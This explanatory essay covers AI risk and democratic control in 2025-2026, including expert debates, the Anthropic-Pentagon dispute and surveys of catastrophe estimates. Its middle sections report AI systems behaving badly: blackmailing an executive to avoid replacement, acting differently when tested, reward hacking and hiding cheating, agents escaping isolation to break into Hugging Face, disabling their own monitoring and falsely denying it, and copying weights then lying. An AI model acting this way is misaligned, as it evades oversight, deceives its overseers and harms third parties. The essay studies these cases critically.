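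Bengio objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else" and asked about the companies and countries left out. His complaint was about who made the decision, so it holds even if the decision was right. There was a good case for the decision. Much of the world runs on the same American software, so a repair in California also protects a hospital in Kenya. But a European bank that had written its own programs got no such protection while it waited.

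LeCun has long preferred the opposite remedy. In 2023 he wrote that if regulation drove out open models, which anyone can download and change, a few companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. Bengio told Nolan that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and that openly releasing one with strong hacking skills could give those skills to criminals. He still sees democratic benefits in openness. Both men fear concentrated power but disagree about how much misuse to accept in order to avoid it. LeCun has the better case for models that translate or tutor, but when a model can hack into a power station, delaying wider access so the owners can fix the weaknesses is worth some temporary inequality.

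Mythos was a mild case of exclusive access. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale in June, with safeguards, so the exclusive period lasted about two months. Nobody has shown that the company used Mythos to gain power over anyone. But no outside institution could have made sure that it didn't, because a company always has its own model before anyone else does.

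The American government soon showed it could overrule the company. Three days after the June release, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This makes a coup by a company's managers look less likely, but it doesn't reassure people who are more afraid of the president.

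### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had been using Claude, disagreed over what the military could do with the model. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions beyond those in the law. It declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security, and Anthropic went to court.

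Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose whom to kill without human involvement. It also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from private companies without a warrant. That mattered less when analysts had to read the records themselves, but AI can combine them into a profile of each person.

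The Pentagon answered that it did not want to spy on Americans unlawfully and that it should decide how to use a lawful tool. No general would want to learn during an operation that a supplier disapproved. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, which is that the president and Congress Americans elect should make decisions about defence, rather than an unelected executive such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

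The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

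Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's risk factors help explain why both sides had a point. A company that can alter a model after the army has come to depend on it could build in a hidden loyalty, so the judges' worry is reasonable even though nobody has shown that Anthropic did this. A government that will accept no limits on what its AI may do is asking for something close to a workforce loyal to its leaders. Congress could settle the matter by forbidding the mass purchase of citizens' data and requiring people to control weapons. Until it does, an official and an executive will negotiate the limits in private.

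The government's conduct weakened its case. Nolan reported that in April, during the lawsuit, the White House was preparing to let federal departments, including the Defense Department, use a version of Mythos. Either officials did not think the company was very dangerous, or they thought they needed it.

After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could still get AI from OpenAI, which announced its own agreement almost at once and said that it contained similar limits. A company's refusal, like a soldier's, therefore works only if enough others refuse too. A company that has watched the government punish a competitor has less reason to refuse.

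### Hinton on Silicon Valley and American democracy

Hinton became openly partisan in the autumn of 2026. In an interview with *The Guardian* on 13 October, he called Donald Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" and said Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" showed he understood "almost nothing" about AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). A week later, Alpañés reported Hinton's warning that Silicon Valley was drifting towards fascism.

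These are political opinions, and only the remark about superintelligence draws on Hinton's expertise. A New York jury did convict Trump of 34 felonies in 2024, a verdict he appealed, but Hinton isn't qualified to diagnose senility. As for Silicon Valley, Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and the heads of several large technology companies donated to his inauguration. But companies that depend on government contracts tend to court whoever is in office, and that isn't fascism. Anthropic was also suing the government at the time.

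Hinton forecast that a Trump victory in the midterms would end American democracy. The Republicans lost, so the forecast will remain untested. The result showed that voters could still punish the party in power, but it is weak evidence about what will happen if officials and soldiers become easier to replace.

Hinton has a stronger basis for his views on universities, having supervised many graduate students. In *Geoffrey Hinton* (Callaway, 2026), he complained that the Trump administration was attacking leading universities and making it harder for foreign graduate students to come. He said that revolutionary ideas typically come from graduate students at such universities. If fewer come, a larger share of the people who understand the strongest AI systems will work for the companies that own them.

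## 2025 and 2026: mass-harm weapons and loss of control

A coup leaves a person in charge, whom others can hope to remove. Some of the pioneers' warnings go further, to events that could kill a large part of the population or leave nobody in charge. People could cause such an event by using AI to make biological weapons or to attack the computers that run banks, hospitals and power stations. An AI system could also cause one by pursuing goals that nobody chose.

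Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reviewed the evidence on both dangers. Over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The senior advisers included Hinton, Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who had doubted that deepfakes would flood elections. His involvement makes it harder to dismiss the report as alarmist. The contributors made no policy recommendations, but they noted that governments that act early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

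### AI in cyberattacks

In a typical cyberattack, the attacker looks for a weakness, writes a program to exploit it, gets into one computer and moves on to others. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to states were using AI for some of these steps. Much of the evidence came from AI companies, which can see what their customers do but also benefit when their models look powerful. Fattahi (2026), in a summary also called *International AI Safety Report 2026*, noted that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions.

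Anthropic described one such campaign in November 2025. A group the company linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only a handful of decisions in each attack. It also said Claude sometimes falsely reported success.

The February report still found that fully autonomous attacks were rare, because AI could not "reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", TechInformed reported. In research settings, agents gave irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. This finding was out of date within five months. An agent doesn't have to be reliable if it can fail without consequence and try again, because a step that fails 99% of the time will still work about ten times in 1,000 tries.

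Governments cannot simply ban the skill, because a program that finds weaknesses helps a computer's owner as much as a thief. An attack could also threaten self-government without killing anyone. Bengio told the news agency AFP, in an interview The Korea Times published, that a shutdown of the banking system would be "still very, very serious". A country without working banks or electricity during election week might have to postpone the vote.

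### Biological weapons

Lack of expertise has kept most people from making biological weapons, and the fear is that AI could supply some of that expertise. Language models can write laboratory instructions, answer technical questions and help when an experiment fails, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's account of the safety report. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because their tests neither showed nor ruled out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such a weapon.

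Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread disease caused no known deaths. It turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested how much language models help beginners with biology tasks in a real laboratory. About half of the 153 participants could use language models, and the rest could use only the internet. Roughly 5% of the first group completed the main series of tasks, compared with 7% of the second. The models therefore gave no measurable advantage in completing the series, although the people who used them did slightly better on most individual tasks. Today's models are much stronger, and the result may not hold for them.

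An experiment of that size also cannot detect the most important change. Suppose 1,000 people want to make such a weapon, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If AI raises each person's chance to one in 10,000, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 9.5%, even though almost everyone would still fail.

The problem extends beyond chatbots to biological AI tools, which are specialised programs for researchers. Fattahi reports that 23% of the best-performing of these tools have potential for misuse. The figure doesn't measure how often people misuse them, and the same tools help people develop medicines.

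An epidemic can lead to restrictions on freedom even where it kills few people. International IDEA, an organisation that supports elections, counted at least 80 countries and territories that postponed votes because of Covid-19. Most held the votes later. A government that feared an epidemic from a home-made pathogen would have a strong argument for reading its citizens' messages, and that power would be harder to reverse than a postponed vote.

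### Why training by reward can teach cheating

Loss of control differs from a user asking for a weapon in that nobody has chosen the harm, so the explanation has to start with how developers train the system. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio begins, as Russell did in 2023, with the goals that a model may pick up from the human writing it imitates. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train it to reason, act as an agent, and behave in ways that human raters approve of. The behaviour continues after training ends and the rewards stop. Bengio adds that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand when applied to these systems, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight.

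Suppose a company rewards a model for every program it writes that passes a set of automatic tests. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time and attempts that tamper with the tests pass 90% of the time, but at first only 1% of attempts involve tampering. If each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to the rewards it has earned, tampering rises to 4% of attempts after one round, 17% after two, 48% after three and 81% after four. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking. Nobody at the company wanted it, and the only programming error it requires is writing tests that a program could tamper with.

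An inspector who withheld the reward from 90% of the tampered programs would reverse the trend, because tampering would then earn the reward only 9% of the time. Catching only 70% would not be enough, because tampering would still earn it 27% of the time. Inspection can also teach concealment, because training favours well-hidden tampering if the inspector catches only the crude kind. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it went on cheating but often stopped mentioning it.

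Human raters can unintentionally have a similar effect. They tend to give higher marks to answers that match their views, so a model can learn to flatter people instead of telling them the truth. Bengio also repeats his 2023 argument that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and adds that human writing is full of examples of self-preservation that a model can imitate.

He presents these explanations as hypotheses. His explanation of cheating is the best supported, because researchers have watched cheating develop during training. His explanation of self-preservation is weaker, because it is hard to tell whether a model has learned a goal or is imitating a character in a story. Companies can also use rewards to discourage cheating, for example by rewarding a model for reporting that a task is impossible, as OpenAI now says it does.

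### Tests in invented companies

In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of 16 AI models, each put in charge of email at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that an executive was going to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

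The researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way for a model to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no such case in ordinary use. Their percentages measure how often models chose blackmail in that scenario and can't tell us how often it would happen elsewhere. They do show that the models' safety training failed to prevent blackmail in at least one situation.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so a test before release could miss a dangerous ability.

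Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a less dramatic setting in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, although some models openly refused some of the work. The result is reassuring about those models in that job, but it doesn't cover opportunities the researchers failed to think of. OpenAI's agents found several of those in July 2026.

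### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, and an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each of which required an agent to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI (2026) said it left off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet.

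OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Many agents that got stuck kept going. They found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and between 9 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the break-in were among those 198 unsolved tasks.

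Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

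The three investigators, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. The company could remove confidential information from their report. They said that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The agents had a narrow reason for attacking Hugging Face. Most of them had already obtained the hidden code by a shortcut, but they had read a published description of the test and inferred that a second check would reject any code obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

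Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Over five days, that is about one every 25 seconds. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the company's public models and data.

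Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, and some declined to take part. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then carried on. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. A single doubter in a human conspiracy of that size could have called the police, but none of these agents alerted OpenAI's staff in time to stop the attack.

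### How long nobody noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, ten days after the attack began, and by then agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The company connected the two events the next day and told the public on 21 July.

Earlier signs had appeared in late May, about seven weeks before the alarm, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI says that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for this test. Wiener wrote in 1960 that people can correct a machine only if they learn in time that something is going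 wrong.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack against it with Anthropic's models, but safeguards meant to stop hackers blocked much of this defensive work. Its staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### How Bengio, Toner and the sceptics read it

Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called the recent incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". The agents of July 2026 did much less than the hypothetical system he described to US senators in 2023, but they showed the hacking skill and lack of supervision that his example required. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the episode "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

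Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, focused more on the law than on the models. Toner (2026) wrote in *Helen Toner*, an article for *Fortune*, that AI developers had long expected such an incident. The American government was by then pressing companies to test their strongest models before release. One of the models responsible was never going to be released, so tests tied to a release date would not have covered it. No rule for frontier models required either company to tell the public or the government about the incident. This matters for democracy because voters cannot ask for rules about events they never hear of.

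In July the AI critic Gary Marcus urged people to keep the episode in proportion. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he pointed out that OpenAI had disabled the usual safeguards, and quoted a software engineer who thought the company's report read like marketing. He argued that the system had not set its own goal and was only trying to cheat on a test. He still called the episode a wake-up call and wanted the industry to slow down or pause.

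He was right about the safeguards. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for customers. That still leaves a risk when companies run many agents. If 5% of agents misbehaved without the safeguards and 0.05% with them, a company running 100,000 agents a day would still have 50 misbehaving agents a day, down from 5,000.

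His point about goals holds only in part. The agents' aim did come from the test, but the investigators later found that many had stopped working on their own tasks and, without being told to, were gathering access and information for the group. The marketing theory is weaker. Another company had already reported the attack to the public, and OpenAI had to admit that it had gone days without noticing what its own models were doing. A company might enjoy the resulting reputation for powerful technology, but a hacking test that stayed inside its own computers could have earned it the same reputation. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* makes a similar argument, and its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

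Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute between people who see the incident as the beginnings of a machine civilisation and security specialists who see an ordinary failure involving exposed passwords and badly isolated software. The specialists are right that ordinary precautions could have prevented it, which is the most encouraging fact about the incident. But when the agents were denied access, they divided up the work of finding another way in, which ordinary software does not do. Talk of a civilisation is also exaggerated, because the agents blocked one another's work, ignored requests to stop, and mostly disappeared when their test runs ended.

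### OpenAI's list of misbehaving agents

The Hugging Face case was the most serious of a series. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

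On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quoted the company's suggestion that this might be "benign" over-persistence, though OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

Nobody can calculate an incident rate from the list, because OpenAI has not published how many tasks its agents carried out in the same months, and the list contains only what staff detected. The list is also a poor basis for comparing companies. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so a company with a shorter public list may just be less open. The Medicare case shows why citizens should care who decides what goes on the list. For about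 three months, a foreign company knew, or could have found out, more about a breach of Australian health data than Australia's elected government knew.

### When citizens cannot tell whom to resist

Such delays give people good reason to distrust AI companies. In November 2026, Paul Christiano argued at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, that a dangerous AI could exploit that distrust. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, used to lead research at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said that an AI working against human control could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals", as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

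Suppose a government learns that an AI system has escaped its owner's control and orders the army to shut down several data centres. Within minutes, millions of people receive messages saying that the government is silencing its critics before an election. Some come from the AI, some from the company that owns it, which wants to protect its business, and some from opposition politicians who believe the claim. Christiano said a person in the street would not know whether the problem was an AI, a government abusing AI or a company abusing it.

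In December 2024, South Koreans could defend their parliament because they knew who had sent the soldiers. In Christiano's scenario, a citizen who blocks the army's way might not know whether they are protecting democracy or the AI. A dishonest president could exploit this confusion by inventing a rogue AI to justify emergency powers, or by blaming an AI for the president's own orders. This resembles the liar's dividend that politicians get from deepfakes.

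There is some evidence for parts of this scenario. Chatbots have persuaded thousands of British adults to sign petitions, so AI can recruit people for small tasks. At Hugging Face, the agents recruited each other and worked together for days, but they never enlisted a person. When one agent proposed a polite email asking a dataset's owner for access, another rejected the idea as manipulation. The AI in Christiano's scenario would also need to understand politics well enough to know which quarrels to inflame, and it would need a lasting aim of its own, which nobody has shown that any system has.

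The defence he implies is also useful without a rogue AI. If independent inspectors can say publicly what a system did, citizens don't have to choose between believing a president and believing a company. But citizens must already trust the inspectors when the emergency begins, and building that trust takes years.

### The steps from an incident to a catastrophe

In the AFP interview that The Korea Times published, Bengio said that "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity", in a future where AI no longer needs people to act in the physical world. A break-in at a software company is very far from that outcome. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide a possible route to it into steps and insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. The table below applies their steps to the July incident.

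| Step | July 2026 | What a catastrophe would also need |
|---|---|---|
| An AI does something dangerous | About 700 agents attacked a company | Dangerous activity that outlasts one test |
| It has serious effects | Agents took data and credentials | Damage to something people need to live |
| The effects spread | Agents also used accounts on other online services | Failures in many countries at once |
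| People fail to stop it | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and OpenAI ended the test runs | Systems that nobody can find or switch off |
| Civilisation suffers a catastrophe | No | Loss of food, power or health care on a huge scale |
| People fail to recover | No | Permanent loss of the ability to rebuild |

The fourth step would change most if a model copied itself to computers beyond its owner's reach. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI could still identify the model behind the attack and restrict access to it. In an earlier test by Apollo Research, Claude 3 Opus copied fake weights that appeared to be its own to another server and then lied about it. A stolen copy of a frontier model would still need many expensive chips to run.

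Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from irreversible collapse and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Extinction is the hardest of the three to bring about, because people live in so many places and adapt in such different ways that some could survive even a worldwide disaster. Anyone who argues that extinction would happen has to explain why every group of survivors would die out. The two researchers give no probability for any of the outcomes.

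They also describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control). Neither quantity has a unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. A growing gap would not prove control had failed, because people may have started with more control than they needed. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that slower progress in AI and better supervision can both reduce the danger.

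Dividing a disaster into steps can make it look less likely than it is, because one cause can break several of the six barriers. For example, an attack that cut off electricity and communications would do damage and also keep people from repairing it. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge this, and add that some steps may happen together or in a different order.

People could permanently lose their influence without a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could hand one decision after another to AI until they no longer had any real say. Handing over decisions does not by itself make the loss permanent. A country that lets AI run its benefit system can take the work back if voters can still elect a government that wants to, courts and officials will enforce the change, and enough people still know how to calculate a benefit.

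## How experts rank the harms and estimate the worst

Several groups of researchers have asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The estimates range from 0.01% to more than 20%, but the questions were very different.

### The ratings of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the other experts' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous colleague to sway the rest. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

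Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by late 2030. An expert who expected moderate damage might put 10 points on "minor", 60 on "substantial", 20 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". Everyone did this twice, first assuming companies and governments would take no further precautions against AI risks, then assuming they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

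| Risk | No further precautions | Cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Some of the labels are misleading. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can copy themselves, deceive or hack, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. "False information" means falsehoods that AI produces or spreads unintentionally, such as a chatbot's invented medical advice. Deliberate disinformation, including most election fakes, was a separate risk and did not make the top five.

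The order within the table means little because the average severity of the first and last risks differs by only 0.05 on the five-point scale. The plausible range for power centralization, 12% to 25%, also overlaps with the 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities. But these experts rated concentrated power about as serious as AI-enabled weapons, although it gets far less attention in films and headlines.

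They also expected precautions to do less about power centralization, lowering the chance of a catastrophe by about two-fifths, compared with more than half for competition. One expert explained that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". The comparison is rough because Saeri and colleagues didn't say which precautions they meant, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a new regulator with the power to break up companies.

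Each expert also chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and deliberate disinformation with 22.1%. No risk came close to a majority, so saying that "the experts" worry most about one danger overstates their agreement.

The experts agreed more about who would suffer. They judged AI's users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for prevention to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. Airline passengers similarly rely on engineers and inspectors, but aviation has mandatory standards and courts that can make a negligent airline pay. Saeri and colleagues consider such arrangements new or absent for AI.

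### What counted as a catastrophe

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of ten areas of harm. The top level was more than a million deaths for physical harm, more than $100 billion for financial loss, and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" for harm to democratic norms. Lock-in means a dictatorship that people can no longer remove.

The catastrophes on this scale vary widely in severity. An AI failure as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, would count as one. The worldwide end of democracy would be far worse. Saeri and colleagues admit that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

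The experts' definition of power centralization included the unequal sharing of AI's benefits, so the 18% for that risk is not the chance of a global dictatorship. An expert who expected a few companies to cause huge financial losses could have given it a high rating without expecting any elections to be abolished. Nobody asked the experts to divide their points between money, lives and democracy.

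The democratic entry also requires a global collapse, so a president using AI to end free elections in a single country of 50 million people would not be enough. The study may therefore exaggerate some dangers to democracy by mixing them with financial losses, and understate others by leaving national collapses below the top level.

### Why the 24 probabilities do not add up

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no further precautions are taken. These figures don't by themselves give the overall chance of at least one catastrophe. Adding them would give at least 180%, which is impossible. The formula for independent risks would give 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if each chance were exactly 10%, but the risks are not independent.

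Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the chance that at least one of the catastrophes on the list would happen, and they warn readers not to infer it. The same event could count under several harms. For example, if a company rushes out a model to beat a rival and a terrorist uses it to make a disease that kills two million people, that could count under competition, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If the other catastrophes happened only together with the most likely one, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. The experts' answers are compatible with anything from that to near certainty.

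### What 22 Europeans feared for democracy

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked more directly about democracy. They ran a policy Delphi, a version of the method meant to bring out policy disagreements rather than reach a consensus. Twenty-nine European policymakers, academics, campaigners and business people took part across two rounds in mid-2024.

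In the first round, 55% of the panel were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, 46% about disinformation, 41% about algorithmic discrimination and 32% about economic disruption. These are shares of the panel, not probabilities. Only 22 people took part, so the percentages correspond to 12, 10, 9 and 7 people. If one person had switched from concentration of power to disinformation, the two would have tied.

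The small panel does not show what European experts in general think, and only two of the 22 worked in industry. Like the much larger study, however, it ranked concentrated power high. Several panelists also said they worried more about AI's near- and medium-term effects on society than about existential risk. Ojanen and colleagues also found that the panel thought greater citizen participation in governing AI was desirable but unlikely.

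### Why forecasters gave much lower numbers

In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had predicted accurately in earlier contests. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for such an event by 2030. The higher figure is about a sixtieth of the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

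The definitions could explain much of that gap, because 800 million deaths is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event half as likely, raising the threshold from a million deaths to 800 million would reduce the 21% to 2.8%. If each tenfold increase makes it a quarter as likely, the result is under 0.4%, close to the tournament's higher figure. Nobody knows the true rate, and some of the Delphi panel's 21% was for catastrophes that would cost money but kill few people.

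The deadline matters as much. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of 800 million deaths at 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100, so a headline could accurately report either number.

Estimates also depend on who is asked, even when the question is the same. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts in a danger may overestimate it, since people who find a danger alarming are more likely to study it. Some of the Delphi participants had also nominated themselves. The superforecasters, however, underestimated how fast AI would progress. Their median forecast for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates, though it doesn't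 show that they were wrong about how dangerous fast progress would be.

More discussion does not seem to close the gap. In a later project, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI debate 11 sceptics for several weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Their estimates were much closer for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of about 40% and 30%, which suggests that much of their dispute was about how soon such outcomes would come.

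Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Obsolete cites, one group of respondents gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median 10% chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but the result suggests that describing a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

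Readers can mistake a list of disasters for a forecast, even if it gives no probabilities. In October 2026, Euronews' *Un panel determina los 2 escenarios más plausibles de extinción masiva* reported that a panel considered nuclear war and the malicious use of AI the two most plausible scenarios for mass extinction by 2100. This ranking only compares the scenarios with one another, so both could still be very unlikely.

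### Hinton's numbers

Hinton's estimates get more attention than any of these surveys. He has usually put the chance at about 10% or between 10% and 20%, but for different events and with different deadlines.

| Date and occasion | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | None given | About 10% |
| December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
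| April 2025, CBS | AI takes control from people | None given | 10–20% |
| August 2025, Ai4 conference | AI wipes out humanity | None given | 10–20% |
| September 2026, BBC *Newsnight* | AI kills everyone | Ten years | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| October 2026, *The Guardian* | Human extinction | The coming decades | 10–20% |
| October 2026, *El País* | AI "will destroy us" | None in the headline | 1% |

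In the 2024 interview, Hinton thought the danger had increased, according to Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024). The CBS number was the chance of AI taking control, which could happen without people dying out. TechSpot also reported it that way, and Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quoted him as calling it a "wild guess". Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* reported that a few months later, in Las Vegas, he gave the same range for the end of humanity. If both answers were precise, they would mean that a takeover almost always ends in extinction. More likely, he was using one range for several kinds of disaster.

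The September 2026 interview followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Coxon had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* reports that when the BBC asked Hinton whether he agreed, he answered that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate but that nobody knew how to make a good one. *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that he thought it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%. He also said that the danger might now be ten years away or less.

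Six weeks later, the headline of Alpañés' interview in *El País* quoted Hinton as denying that he was a "doomer" and putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. The headline sets no deadline, which makes the contradiction worse, because the chance that AI will ever destroy humanity includes the chance that it will do so in the next ten years. If 10% within ten years is reasonable, 1% without a deadline is much too low. Hinton may have changed his mind, spoken loosely, or meant something narrower by "destroy". His words may also have been translated into Spanish and back into English, since *El País* is a Spanish newspaper.

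His other numbers do not fit together exactly either. If the yearly risk stayed the same, a 10% chance in ten years would mean a 27% chance in 30 years, which is above the 10% to 20% he gave in October for the coming decades. The yearly risk could fall if people learned to control AI, but he did not present a calculation based on that.

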